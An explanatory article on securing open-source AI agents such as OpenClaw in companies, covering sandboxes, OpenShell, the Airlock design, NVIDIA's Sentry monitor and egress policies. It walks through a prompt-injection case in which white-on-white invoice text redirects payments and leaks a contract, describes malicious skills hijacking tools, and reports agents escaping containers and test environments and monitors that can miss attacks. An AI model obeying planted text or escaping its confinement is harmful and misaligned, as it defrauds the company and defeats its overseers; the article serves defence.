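# Enterprise security for open-source AI agents with access to calendars, payments and documents

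## What these agents do and what a security wrapper adds

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that lets a large language model act on a computer through its owner's accounts. The owner writes to it in a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and it reads mail, edits files, moves appointments, drives a web browser and runs commands. It can also act without waiting for a message, and Fortune (2026) described it as "always on". People call this kind of software an agent. The term is used loosely, and the most usable definition comes from the programmer Simon Willison, who says an agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026), a study from TU Berlin and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, adopts that definition because it fits many systems and still specifies how they run.

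Connecting such an agent to a company's invoices, contracts and bank creates a risk that ordinary office software does not pose, because a language model chooses each operation based on the text it has just read, including text from strangers. A security wrapper is software that runs an existing agent, without rewriting it, and enforces limits on what it can access and do. These limits are supposed to hold regardless of what the model produces.

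Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Warelay. After several more name changes, the project became OpenClaw at the end of January 2026, and by May it had more than 360,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised that the program would "live in a foundation as an open source project".

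That foundation was operating by July. OpenClaw's launch post, *Introducing the OpenClaw Foundation*, describes it as an American non-profit that has a full-time staff and keeps the code under the permissive MIT licence. In its documentation for corporate buyers, OpenClaw says the project has more than thirty sponsors, including OpenAI, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Tencent, and that they are sponsors, not owners. The foundation's independence matters to buyers because it signs the releases they will install. That independence is somewhat weaker in practice than on paper, because Steinberger still makes the technical decisions while working for OpenAI, which is also a major donor.

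### How a message becomes an action

Suppose a company runs a finance assistant on OpenClaw. A supplier emails an invoice for 4,800 euros. The assistant's job is to read the invoice, check the delivery date against the calendar and the price against the contract, and prepare the payment.

The email arrives as an event. Events can also be chat messages, signals from other programs or entries in a timetable, and they all come in through the gateway, the trusted component that holds the connections, settings and credentials and passes work to the agent. (A credential is a password, key or token that proves the right to use an account.) The gateway checks whether this sender may trigger the agent at all. If so, the runtime, meaning the ordinary program around the model, collects the context. Pirch and colleagues write this step as a function,

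p = f(I, M, T, S, C),

where p is the system prompt, the opening text that the model receives. I stands for the agent's identity, M for relevant memories, T for the available tools, S for the descriptions of installed skills and C for the history of the session. The runtime puts the event itself, here the email, after p, and the two together start a message list.

The runtime then starts a loop by sending the whole list to the model and adding the model's output to the list. If the output contains a tool call, the runtime parses it, runs the tool with the given arguments, and adds the result to the list. It sends the longer list back to the model and repeats the process until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches its maximum number of steps. For the invoice, this might take four tool calls: open the attachment, look up the delivery in the calendar, open the contract,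 and prepare a payment of 4,800 euros to the account on the invoice. The gateway then delivers a short reply to the employee in charge, who may see only that reply, although the list now contains the invoice, the calendar entry and the full contract.

The model only produces text, and the runtime turns that text into operations on the mailbox or the bank account. Nearly every control on these agents works between the model's output and the operation.

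A tool is an executable program with a defined set of arguments, such as one that searches the web, queries a calendar, sends an email or runs a shell command. A skill is an add-on that tells the agent how to do a kind of task, and it may include its own programs. A skill for processing invoices, for example, is mostly prose. Which tools run, and in what order, depends on the model at that moment, so the same skill can produce different tool calls on different days. Pirch and colleagues say that people often mistake skills for fixed procedures. Online marketplaces offered over a million skills by May 2026.

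Memory is what the agent keeps between sessions. In OpenClaw, it consists of text files that both the user and the agent can edit. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists five default files: one each for information about the user, the agent's identity, rules for its behaviour, its tools, and a schedule for when it wakes up and which application it connects to. The finance assistant can record that a certain supplier always invoices in two parts, and that note will affect its work next month, whether or not it is correct.

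### Why planted text works

An attacker could add a line to the supplier's invoice in white text on a white background. In it, the attacker could claim that the supplier has changed banks, give a new account number for this and all later payments, and tell the reader to send the current contract to an outside address "for verification". An employee who opens the invoice would not see the line, but the assistant would receive it with the rest of the text.

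Prompt injection is text in a message, page or file that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. Researchers call it indirect when the text is inside something the model was reading for another purpose. *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, a survey from Xi'an Jiaotong University (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026), lists web pages, retrieved documents, emails and tool outputs as places where such text can be hidden. If the injection succeeds, the original task no longer determines what the agent does next, even though each step may look like normal work.

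Such an attack can succeed because the message list puts the company's rules, the employee's request and the supplier's invoice into one sequence of text, and the model computes its next output from the whole sequence. The runtime labels the parts so that a tool result looks different from a user's request. But the labels are also text, and training makes the model tend to respect them without guaranteeing that it will. Wang and colleagues cite work in which attackers forged such labels inside ordinary content, making it harder to distinguish what a user had asked for from what a tool had returned.

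Conventional computers once had a similar weakness. They keep programs and data in the same memory, and an attacker who could write data could sometimes get the machine to run it. Pirch and colleagues compare the problem to this one and its remedy, data execution prevention, in which the system marks areas of memory as either writable or executable and the processor refuses to run anything from the writable areas. Language models have no widely adopted equivalent that would mark an invoice as data and prevent the model from following instructions in it.

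Even a perfect label would not fully solve the problem, because an honest invoice also contains an account number and a request to pay, and the assistant is meant to act on that request. Suppliers sometimes change banks, so a new account number is not proof of fraud. The forged line differs from a true one in who wrote it and with what authority, and the assistant cannot determine either from the wording alone.

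OpenClaw-style agents usually include warnings in their instruction files telling the model to ignore manipulative text such as forged invoices. Pirch and colleagues point out that only the model applies these warnings, so later text can override them. They judge that making models resistant to manipulation "seems infeasible in the foreseeable future". That may be too pessimistic, since better models will fall for fewer forged invoices, but an attacker can send more at almost no cost, and one success may be enough.

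Memory can also let a single successful attack keep working for months. The hidden line covers all later payments, so if an agent saves the new account number in its notes, the number will still be there when the next genuine invoice arrives. OpenClaw partly addresses this by recording where each piece of memory came from and keeping material from untrusted sources out of the process that forms lasting memories.

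### Outsiders, malicious skills and plain mistakes

The attacker who writes the hidden line is an outsider with no password and no access to the company's machines, and can only put words where the agent will read them. Pirch and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the agent's source code, default settings and tool names, which is fair for open-source software. They treat the model as wholly untrusted, much as operating system designers treat a user who might click on anything, so the system around it has to stay secure whatever the model does.

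A malicious skill, by contrast, gets in because somebody at the company installs it. Say the accounts department adds a skill that promises to read scanned invoices more accurately. Its written instructions can mislead the model, much as the hidden line does. But if the skill brings its own program, that program, once running, can open the contract and upload it without misleading the model at all. Pirch and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which a skill changes the list of places where the computer looks for programs, so that the agent calls a trusted tool by name and gets the attacker's substitute. They also report that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026. Wang and colleagues cite a much larger figure from Cisco, which found at least one vulnerability in 26% of about 31,000 public skills. But a vulnerability is a flaw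 that somebody could exploit, and most of those skills may have honest authors.

An agent can also make harmful mistakes when no attacker is involved. It might read "4.800,00" on a German supplier's invoice as 4.80 euros instead of 4,800 and prepare a payment for the wrong amount. It might treat the planned delivery date in the calendar as proof that the goods arrived, or open the contract of a different supplier with a similar name and approve the wrong price. Wang and colleagues list failures in the model's reasoning alongside prompt injection and malicious skills as causes of unintended operations. These failures get less attention than they deserve, perhaps because they don't involve an attacker.

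The distinction matters when a company chooses its controls, because each control stops only some of these failures. A filter that searches documents for hidden instructions will not flag "4.800,00". Scanning skills before installation does not check the supplier's email. Checking every payment against the company's own register of suppliers and amounts would stop a wrong transfer whether a forger, a skill or a misread comma caused it, but it would not stop the agent from emailing the contract out.

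### Four designs, and why a company might wrap

Pirch and colleagues sort OpenClaw-style agents into four families and use the most popular member of each to represent it. OpenClaw represents the vanilla family. Its developers aim to support many messaging channels, tools and integrations. Developers in this family tend to add protections in ways that keep the agents easy to use.

Other agents are designed around security from the start. The developers of IronClaw rebuilt the idea in Rust, a programming language that rules out many memory errors, and run its tools inside sandboxes, which limit the files, programs and networks a process can reach. IronClaw has fewer features as a result. Minimal agents such as Nanobot are designed to be easy to read. Nanobot's core loop is fewer than 6,000 lines of Python, short enough for a reviewer to read in full. However, a small program can still have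 full access to a user's mailbox.

Security wrappers run an existing agent inside a controlled environment. Some, such as Docker Sandbox, accept any agent, while NVIDIA wrote NemoClaw specifically for OpenClaw. NemoClaw puts the agent and its configuration in a container, a sealed-off package with its own view of the file system, where the agent cannot change its own settings or the system's programs. A gateway outside the agent's control filters network connections and traffic to the model.

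In May 2026 OpenClaw had 366,200 stars on GitHub, Nanobot 41,300, NemoClaw 19,900 and IronClaw 12,100. Stars measure curiosity more than use, but they suggest where the skills, integrations and volunteer labour are, which is the main reason to wrap OpenClaw rather than rewrite it. Pirch and colleagues argue that retrofitting security into a finished agent is difficult and error-prone, and that a safer rewrite tends to lose the breadth of support that makes an agent useful. A company that rewrites OpenClaw also has to maintain its own version of a program that changes every few weeks. A wrapper leaves the original unchanged, so the company can take each update as it comes.

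The wrapper cannot clean up the message list. With NemoClaw around it, the finance assistant still receives the hidden line, and the model may still produce the call that sends out the contract. The wrapper can only change what happens to that call. An assistant that deals with suppliers has to be able to email them, and one that prepares payments has to reach the payment system, so a wrapper that blocked those routes would be safe but would stop the assistant from doing its job. Unsurprisingly, when Pirch and colleagues attacked all four representative wrappers, they found none that stopped every attack.

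### NemoClaw and OpenClaw Enterprise

NVIDIA released NemoClaw on 16 March 2026, in the week of its GTC conference. NVIDIA (2026) calls it a "reference stack", meaning an example setup that others can use or adapt. One command installs OpenClaw with NVIDIA's open Nemotron models and OpenShell, the runtime that isolates the agent and enforces its policies.

At the same conference, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, offered a rule of thumb, reported in Computer Weekly's *Why OpenClaw agents are the next big enterprise challenge* (2026). Under this rule, a company should allow an agent any two of three capabilities at one time, but never all three: access to sensitive information, code execution and communication with the outside world. The rule is good for finding the worst configurations, but it does not catch the invoice case. An assistant that reads contracts and sends email complies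 because it has only two of the capabilities, yet those two are enough to leak the contract. The rule also does not cover spending money.

In the spring of 2026, NVIDIA labelled NemoClaw alpha software and "not production-ready", and told users in its *Overview* not to run it in production. The project appears to have widened since then. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw*, an undated later copy of the project's description on a third-party code directory, directs all future development to a new set-up method named Agent Configs and adds support for two more agents, Hermes and LangChain Deep Agents Code. OpenClaw remains the default.

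Meanwhile, OpenClaw's own developers moved towards serving companies. Version 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026, when public interest had fallen well below its March peak, according to Franzen (2026) in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*. The release added shared team sessions, role-based permissions, approval controls and stronger sandboxing. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) followed in October. Its additions included full backups.

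On 29 September the foundation announced OpenClaw Enterprise, or OCE, an open-source system for managing many agents in one organisation. Lin (2026), in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, describes it as a control plane, the layer from which administrators set up agents, govern them and audit their actions. OCE is broader than a wrapper around one agent. It keeps the workloads of different groups apart, and a company can swap in its own model, sandbox or agent program. OpenAI started the project and donated it to the foundation, and Red Hat and NVIDIA joined the development. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to companies, had become a sponsor of the foundation three weeks earlier (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*).

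Lin offered OCE for internal pilots only and promised version 1.0 for later in 2026, but it seems not to have been released by early December. Lin's two named pilot users, Red Hat and OpenAI, both helped to build the system. Hof (2026), in *Red Hat introduces sandbox for OpenClaw agents*, reports that Red Hat staff explained at the KubeCon conference in late October how OpenShell, NVIDIA's runtime, governs OpenClaw agents, so the runtime has now spread well beyond NemoClaw.

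OpenClaw's developers dispute that their agent needs a wrapper. They argue in the documentation that many agents keep the loop, the credentials and the command shell in a single process, and that putting this process in a virtual machine leaves everything valuable on the same side of the trust boundary, the line that nothing should cross without a check. OpenClaw can instead leave the credentials with the gateway and move only execution into a sandbox, such as OpenShell. This is a sound argument against crude wrapping, though the developers have a product to promote. It also assumes that someone has configured the installation. According to the same documentation, OpenClaw's sandboxing is off by default, and the agent's commands run on the gateway's own machine without asking for approval.

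## Isolation: separating the agent from what enforces its limits

When an agent's commands run on the gateway's own machine, a command that goes wrong can reach the credentials, settings and logs that are there to limit the agent. Isolation puts a barrier between the commands and these resources by restricting which files a process (a running program) can open, which other programs it can touch and which networks it can use. Permission is the separate decision to allow or refuse a particular action within those limits.

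Tool policies and sandboxes are each weak without the other. In an example from OpenClaw's documentation, an administrator removes an agent's file-writing tool but leaves its shell tool. The agent looks read-only but can still write files through shell commands, because the tool policy restricts tools by name, regardless of what they can do. OpenClaw relies on the sandbox to restrict those effects, which it can do by making the files themselves unwritable. But a sandbox that lets the agent reach the bank doesn't limit the size of a payment, whether it is 4.80 euros or 4,800.

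### Four barriers and what each one relies on

The weakest barrier is the ordinary process. An operating system gives each process its own memory and runs it under a user account. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks every request for a file or device against that account's rights. An agent running under an accountant's user account can therefore open everything the accountant can. In *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) advise giving the agent its own limited account, so that an attacker who takes it over gets only that account's files. The company still has to trust the kernel and every program that runs with administrator rights.

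Processes in a container have their own view of the files, the network and the other programs on the machine, but they still use the host's kernel. The company therefore has to trust that kernel and whoever set up the container, because one unnecessary shared folder can undo the separation. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, sorted 470 notices of security flaws in OpenClaw from the first months of 2026. Thirty-nine concerned the container boundary, two of them critical and fourteen of high severity. The researchers found that OpenClaw had never enforced the isolation itself and relied entirely on the settings of the container software. The agent's own tool calls supplied some of those settings, including shared folders and network access.

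By August, OpenClaw's developers were describing a stricter default container with no network access, a read-only system and no administrator rights. When OpenClaw shares a host folder with the container, it checks the path twice, the second time after following any links, so that a harmless-looking name cannot lead to a forbidden folder. No setting can switch off the list of forbidden credential and system folders.

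A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones. The company has to trust the hypervisor and whoever runs the host, since the host can read the virtual machine's memory. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes a design in which a company first moves its agents off employees' laptops and into one virtual machine per user, then adds OpenShell inside those machines in a second phase. That order suits a cautious buyer because IT departments are already familiar with virtual machines and OpenShell is new.

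In a confidential virtual machine, the processor hides the machine's memory and internal state from the host and the hypervisor. Arm, AMD and Intel each have a version. The company no longer has to trust the cloud provider's software with its data, only the processor and its firmware, the low-level code that comes with the hardware. The host can still pause the machine or deny it computing time. The machine can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it started with. An outsider can check the attestation before giving the machine a password, but it doesn't prove that the software is still intact an hour later.

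*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Imperial College London and Microsoft, reports that agents have escaped from both containers and virtual machines. A company therefore has to consider what an escaped agent would find outside the barrier, as well as how strong the barrier is. If the program that enforces the agent's rules is there, the agent can rewrite them.

### How OpenShell confines an agent

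NemoClaw relies on OpenShell for isolation, so a company evaluating NemoClaw's isolation is evaluating OpenShell's. The trade magazine Open Source For You describes OpenShell as a framework that adds agent-specific rules to existing Linux security features. NVIDIA compares the result to a browser tab, which keeps a web page from interfering with the rest of the computer. This comparison makes the agent seem somewhat safer than it is, because the finance assistant has to read its owner's contracts to do its job, and a web page rarely needs that access.

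Abdollahi and colleagues, who took OpenShell apart to rebuild it, describe four main parts: a gateway, a supervisor for each agent, a broker and a compute driver. OpenShell's gateway is a different program from OpenClaw's, although both are trusted control points. To set up the finance assistant, an administrator gives OpenShell's gateway lists of the network destinations the assistant may contact and the files it may use, along with the credentials it needs. The gateway passes the job to the compute driver, which creates two separate environments, for example two containers. One is the assistant's sandbox and the other holds its supervisor. The driver also blocks all of the sandbox's network routes except the channel to the supervisor.

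Inside the sandbox, the broker, a small process without special rights, starts the assistant as its child process and applies two Linux features to it. The first is seccomp, which filters system calls, the requests a program must make to the kernel to open a file or a network connection. OpenShell uses seccomp to block dangerous calls and to intercept every call that concerns a network connection.

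The other feature, Landlock, restricts file access. The administrator lists which paths the assistant may read and which it may also change, and the kernel blocks access to all others. NVIDIA stresses that this happens below the application, so no instruction to the model can alter it. The limits also apply to code the assistant has just written and to other programs it starts, as NVIDIA notes in its architecture overview. The malicious skill is therefore under the same limits, because its program runs as a descendant of the assistant's process.

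Suppose the assistant needs to look up a delivery on the supplier's website. The broker intercepts its connection request and forwards it to the supervisor, which compares the destination with the administrator's list. If the destination is on the list, the supervisor adds any credential the request needs, opens the connection itself and passes data between the assistant and the website, so the assistant never connects directly.

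OpenShell locks the file rules when it creates the sandbox, so an administrator who wants to change them has to destroy the sandbox and build another. Network rules can change while the agent is running, according to NVIDIA's documentation. This helps when a new supplier comes up mid-task, but it also lets a busy administrator widen the list of permitted connections one exception at a time. NVIDIA (2026) offers a remedy in its October description of the OpenShell reference architecture, a recommended way to deploy the runtime. A policy prover checks mathematically that a policy's permissions stay within a limit set by the organisation. If that limit allows email to any address, the prover will approve a policy that lets the agent email the contract to an outsider.

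An assistant that takes over the broker can send the supervisor false requests, but the supervisor checks them like any others. NVIDIA describes the supervisor as running "completely separate to the sandbox", which in the default setup that Abdollahi and colleagues describe means two containers. Containers on the same machine share a kernel, and this is the weaker point, because an agent that gained control of the kernel would also gain control of its supervisor.

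The separation also appears to be recent. In August 2026, Open Source For You was still describing a supervisor that launched the agent process itself, a job the broker now does. NVIDIA first presented OpenShell as an early preview, and Abdollahi and colleagues used version 0.1.2. For software this new, NVIDIA's early claim that a compromised agent "cannot override policies, or leak credentials or private data" was too strong. The same announcement makes an exception for data that the policy allows out, which is where most of the risk lies for an assistant that writes to suppliers.

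### Where the model loop, credentials and commands sit

OpenShell treats the whole agent as untrusted, including the loop that calls the model. OpenClaw's own design keeps that loop on the trusted side, with the gateway.

| Arrangement | Model loop | Real credentials | Commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-process agent in a virtual machine | Virtual machine | Same virtual machine | Same virtual machine |
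| OpenClaw as first installed | Gateway's machine | Gateway's machine | Gateway's machine |
| OpenClaw with a sandbox | Gateway's machine | Gateway's machine | Sandbox |
| OpenShell around all of OpenClaw | Sandbox | Supervisor | Sandbox |

In the single-process design, the virtual machine still protects the rest of the company from the agent. With OpenClaw's split, an administrator can send commands to a local container, another computer, a rented cloud sandbox or OpenShell.

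OpenClaw can also move a whole coding session to a throwaway cloud machine. The machine receives credentials created for that job, which expire after ten minutes. It holds no lasting password for the model provider or any cloud account, and its requests to the model go through the gateway. On each turn, the machine receives only a limited part of the conversation and keeps no copy. An attacker who took it over would therefore find little to steal and have little time to use it.

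The developers argue that OpenClaw's approach changes what a compromised sandbox can reach, while that of rival agents that move only the terminal to the cloud does not. This seems overstated, because moving only the terminal also separates the commands from the credentials. The advantage of OpenClaw's cloud session is that much more of the work leaves the trusted machine.

The case against OpenClaw's split is that it requires a great deal of trust in the gateway. The loop on the trusted side has to handle text from strangers and output from a model that may have been manipulated, and any flaw in that handling is right next to the credentials. In the version that Suwansathit and colleagues studied in April 2026, the agent program also ran some tools, such as those for reading files and fetching web pages, inside its own process. The gateway's connection interface accounted for 121 of the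 470 flaws, more than any other part. Some of that is because researchers look hardest at the most important component, but the number should still concern a company that relies on the gateway as its trust boundary.

Running all of OpenClaw inside OpenShell avoids relying on OpenClaw's code, but it adds a second system to configure and update. It is the better choice for a company that gives the agent payment access. A company that trusts OpenClaw's developers and worries mainly about the model can reasonably use the split, running only the commands in OpenShell or a container.

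Neither arrangement separates employees from one another. OpenClaw's developers say that one gateway is one trust domain, and that its user roles are for people who already trust each other. If the accounts department must not see the personnel department's files, each needs its own gateway. OpenClaw can create a separate container for each group, with its own credentials and network, but in August the developers still labelled this feature experimental.

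### Whether the sandbox is on

According to OpenClaw's August 2026 documentation, sandboxing is off by default. This conflicts with a June report by Zheng and colleagues that, since versions 2026.3.31 and 2026.4.1, any execution without its own configuration runs in the sandbox automatically "if a runtime environment is present".

Both statements can be true, because OpenClaw treats whether a sandbox is on separately from where commands run once it is. On a fresh installation the sandbox is off, so commands run on the gateway's machine. After an administrator turns it on, commands without an explicit destination run in the sandbox, and OpenClaw rejects any individual call that tries to run on the host instead. Read this way, the condition in the June paper requires an active sandbox, not just container software installed on the computer. The paper's advice fits this reading, since its first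 recommendation is to turn on sandboxing.

It is safest for a company to assume that a new installation has no sandbox. The developers' statement is the later of the two, and developers have little reason to understate their own product's protection. A later release could change the default again, so an administrator should check each installation. The command "openclaw sandbox explain" prints where commands will run, and "openclaw security audit" reports settings that have drifted. Naming the sandbox explicitly as the destination also helps, because OpenClaw then refuses to run a command if no sandbox is available, instead of silently running it on the host.

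Sandboxing doesn't stop malicious instructions in a web page from reaching the agent's command system, although Zheng and colleagues write that it does. The model still reads the page and can still issue the command, which then runs inside the sandbox. Zheng and colleagues concede this a paragraph later, warning that a sandboxed agent can be manipulated into misusing whatever is within its permitted scope.

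### Airlock: a second protected machine for the supervisor

If the supervisor shares a kernel with the agent, a single escape can compromise both. Putting them in the same confidential virtual machine protects them from the host but leaves the supervisor just as exposed to the agent. In a design published in November 2026, Abdollahi and colleagues run the agent in one confidential virtual machine and OpenShell's gateway, supervisor and compute driver in another, which they call the Airlock machine.

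The agent's machine has no usable network card or disk. Its only two connections to the outside, one for network traffic and one for files, both lead to the Airlock machine. When the agent opens a file, the Airlock machine checks the request against the file policy and then reads the disk. When the agent tries to contact a website, the supervisor checks the destination and makes the connection. The two machines exchange data through a region of memory that the host cannot read, and firmware prevents the agent's machine from sharing memory with anything else.

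The researchers assume a very capable opponent. The agent may be malicious from the start and may have full control of its own machine, including the kernel, and the host may be conspiring with it. As long as the hardware, the firmware and the Airlock machine hold, they guarantee four things:

- File and network requests remain subject to the policy.
- The agent cannot read the credentials in the Airlock machine, which uses them only for approved requests.
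- The host cannot read or alter the traffic between the two machines.
- The agent cannot change or suppress the log.

The Airlock machine also copies its log to an outside ledger that accepts new entries and never changes old ones. An attacker who later took over the machine could alter only the last few seconds of records that had not yet been sent. Even in those seconds, the attacker could not alter the records of new encrypted web connections, because each connection waits until its record is in the ledger.

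Airlock does not protect against physical attacks, faults in the processor or firmware, or an attacker who stops the service. It reduces the hidden ways the agent's machine could signal to the host, such as through timing, but does not eliminate them. Data on the disk needs separate protection. Airlock also does not guarantee that the agent's output is correct or that the agent will not misuse a service it is allowed to use, for example by sending a payment to a forged account through the company's real bank connection.

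Another weakness is that the design relies on a lot of trusted software. The Airlock machine runs a complete Linux kernel, the supervisor, and the programs that serve files and traffic, all of which must process data from a hostile agent without error. The attack surface is still much smaller than that of an ordinary container. The researchers base their case for its security on the design. Their measurements concern speed, and they report no attempt to attack the prototype.

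Those measurements may not match real hardware, because no commercial processor with Arm's version of the technology was available at the time. The researchers tested the functions in an emulator and measured speed on a small development board that imitates the missing hardware in software. Throughput between the agent and the supervisor was 51–70% lower than between two programs inside one virtual machine, while OpenShell's usual two containers stayed within 13% of that baseline. Even the slowest result, 4.1 gigabits per second, exceeded the 2.5 that the board's own network card can handle, so the loss would rarely limit traffic to the outside world. Short messages travelled slightly faster than in the baseline. Most file operations slowed by 14% at most, but throughput dropped by 35% for small writes that had to reach the disk before the program could continue.

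For an ordinary user, the delay was small. The researchers ran OpenClaw with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on twelve tasks, six times each. The average task took 85.7 seconds under plain OpenShell and 91.4 seconds under Airlock, or 7% longer. Processing time on the computer itself rose by a third, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds, but the agent spent more than 70% of the total time waiting for the model. Sending records to the outside ledger raised the average to 95.0 seconds, about 11% above plain OpenShell. These averages are rough because the number of steps varied between runs, and disk-heavy tasks even finished 4% faster under Airlock. The researchers did not check whether the agent's answers were right.

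If these figures hold on real hardware, speed is not a good reason to reject the design, since a finance assistant that takes ten seconds longer to process an invoice is just as useful. Availability is the bigger obstacle, because the prototype depends on modified firmware, and the researchers leave versions for AMD and Intel processors to future work.

### NVIDIA's separate hardware monitor

NVIDIA is pursuing a similar aim with separate hardware. On 28 September, after several AI laboratories had reported agents breaking out of test environments, it presented its Open Agent Safety Platform, a reference design that pairs OpenShell with a monitoring system called Sentry (NVIDIA, 2026). OpenShell and the agents run on NVIDIA's Vera processors. Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a data processing unit (a network device with its own processor that works independently of the host computer). An agent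 that took over the whole host would still not control the device.

NVIDIA gives five principles for the platform. Organisations should be able to verify a policy, enforcement should happen outside the agent's environment, and the operator should control the path to the model. An agent should gain authority only as people gain insight into its reasoning. Laboratories, companies and hardware makers should share responsibility. The principle about insight is the hardest to apply, because a model's written reasoning may not show why it acted.

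The emphasis on the path to the model makes sense because the whole message list travels along it. A device there can inspect nearly all the information the agent has, and blocking the path soon stops the agent. According to NVIDIA's technical account of Sentry (2026), BlueField-4 sits on the only path to the model. A component called DOCA Tower decrypts the traffic and compares each request with the operator's rules. Another, DOCA Argus, reads the memory of the agent's environment from outside and checks for signs of tampering, such as a program not on the approved list. Specialised AI models also classify the agent's communications to detect behaviour that departs from its purpose. Sentry can cut off an agent within milliseconds.

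The model's reply, which contains the tool call, passes through Sentry before the runtime can act on it. If Sentry inspects the reply on the way, it can stop the email with the contract. NVIDIA also allows the classifiers to inspect a copy of the traffic, but then the email may have been sent by the time they raise an alarm. The figure of milliseconds describes how fast Sentry reacts once it has recognised a problem, not how often the classifiers recognise one. The classifiers are themselves models and can make mistakes.

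A company that installs Sentry also gathers its secrets in a new place. The device has to decrypt the finance assistant's traffic to inspect it, so whoever administers the device can presumably read the contract.

The design suits data centres better than a small accounts department. NVIDIA reports that the cloud company CoreWeave fitted more than 11,000 agent environments into a single rack of Vera processors, which suggests that the intended customers are large operators. LeMagIT's *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* (2026), a French trade press report, welcomes the familiar building blocks but judges the cost and management effort considerable for now. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in concluding that agent safety requires its hardware. Abdollahi and colleagues have no such device to sell, but they too see moving the Airlock machine's work to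 a data processing unit as a sensible next step.

### The invoice inside a sandbox

For the finance assistant, isolation helps most against the malicious skill. The skill's program starts inside the sandbox, which has no payroll files, stored passwords or direct route to the internet. It cannot switch off the supervisor or erase a log kept outside the sandbox. It can read the contract, because the assistant needs access to it, but can send the contract only through a connection that the supervisor allows.

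Isolation does much less against an instruction hidden in an invoice. The assistant can still email out the contract through the approved mail connection, or send a payment through the approved bank connection even if the account is forged or the amount misread. It can also save the new account number, because an administrator who wants it to keep notes has to make its memory files writable.

An administrator can still reduce the damage by limiting what goes into the sandbox. If the assistant gets a new sandbox for each invoice, containing only a read-only copy of that supplier's contract, an attacker who deceives the assistant can expose only that contract instead of the whole archive. Whether the assistant can send the contract to the attacker depends on which addresses the mail connection accepts.

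## Limits on destinations and documents

The egress policy sets which outside destinations an agent may contact, including which addresses the mail connection accepts. A file policy lists the folders the agent may read and those it may also change. OpenShell enforces the egress policy in the supervisor and the file policy in the kernel, so the agent cannot edit either. The administrator still has to decide what goes on the lists, and even a carefully written list lets some leaks through.

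### A default-deny policy for the finance assistant

Both policies deny access by default, so the agent can reach only what the administrator has listed. A list of forbidden destinations would offer little protection, because an attacker can register a new address in minutes.

OpenShell takes its policies from a text file. An abridged one for the finance assistant, with made-up folders and hosts, might look like this:

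```yaml
version: 1
filesystem_policy:
  read_only:
    - /work/invoices
    - /work/contracts/supplier-a
  read_write:
    - /work/drafts
    - /tmp
landlock:
  compatibility: hard_requirement
network_policies:
  supplier_site:
    endpoints:
      - host: orders.supplier-a.example
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        access: read-only
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/local/bin/openclaw
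  company_mail:
    endpoints:
      - host: mail.company.example
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow: { method: GET, path: "/messages/**" }
          - allow: { method: POST, path: "/send" }
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/local/bin/openclaw
```

The assistant can open incoming invoices and one supplier's contract, but it can change files only in the drafts and temporary folders. It cannot open the payroll files or the other contracts because, according to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, any path not listed as read-only or read-write is inaccessible.

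Landlock permissions add up, so marking a contract read-only has no effect if it is in a folder the agent can write to. NemoClaw makes the agent's working folder writable, so a contract that must not change belongs outside it.

The "hard_requirement" line replaces the default, "best_effort", under which OpenShell logs a warning and starts the agent without Landlock if the kernel doesn't support it. NVIDIA considers the default appropriate for most deployments, and NemoClaw uses it. For an assistant that handles contracts, "hard_requirement" seems better, even though one mistyped folder name will stop the sandbox from starting.

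In the network part, each entry gives a host, a port, the permitted operations and the programs that may use them. The assistant may fetch pages from the supplier's order site, and read and send messages through the company's mail server. OpenShell identifies the calling program by its path and by a hash, a fingerprint of the program's contents, and refuses the request if someone has replaced the program since its first use. An administrator who doesn't yet know what the assistant needs can write "audit" in place of "enforce". OpenShell then logs violations but lets the traffic through, so the administrator should later change the setting back.

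### NemoClaw's default destinations

NVIDIA's *Network Policies* lists the destinations a new NemoClaw sandbox can reach by default: NVIDIA's model service; the skill marketplace ClawHub; OpenClaw's website, catalogue and documentation; and the npm registry, a public store of JavaScript packages. The list doesn't include mail, chat, calendar or banking services.

In April 2026, the list also included GitHub, Telegram and the model company Anthropic, according to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026). GitHub and Telegram now each require a preset, a ready-made set of rules for one service. This is an improvement, but an administrator with an older installation should check which list it has.

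During set-up, the administrator also picks a tier, which adds presets to the baseline:

| Tier | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Restricted | Nothing by default |
| Balanced (the default) | Software package stores, AI model downloads, web search |
| Open | The above, plus chat services, Outlook mail, the project tracker Jira, weather and reference sites |
| Personal | Any host on ports 80 and 443, the usual ports for web traffic |

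The Balanced tier suits programmers, but a finance assistant doesn't need to install packages and is better off with the Restricted tier plus individual entries for mail, the calendar and the bank. The Personal tier removes default deny for nearly all web traffic, so the agent can send data to any reachable service on web ports without anyone's approval. NVIDIA recommends it only for trusted personal work. The Personal tier can't be removed from an existing NemoClaw sandbox, so an administrator who wants to change it has to create a new one.

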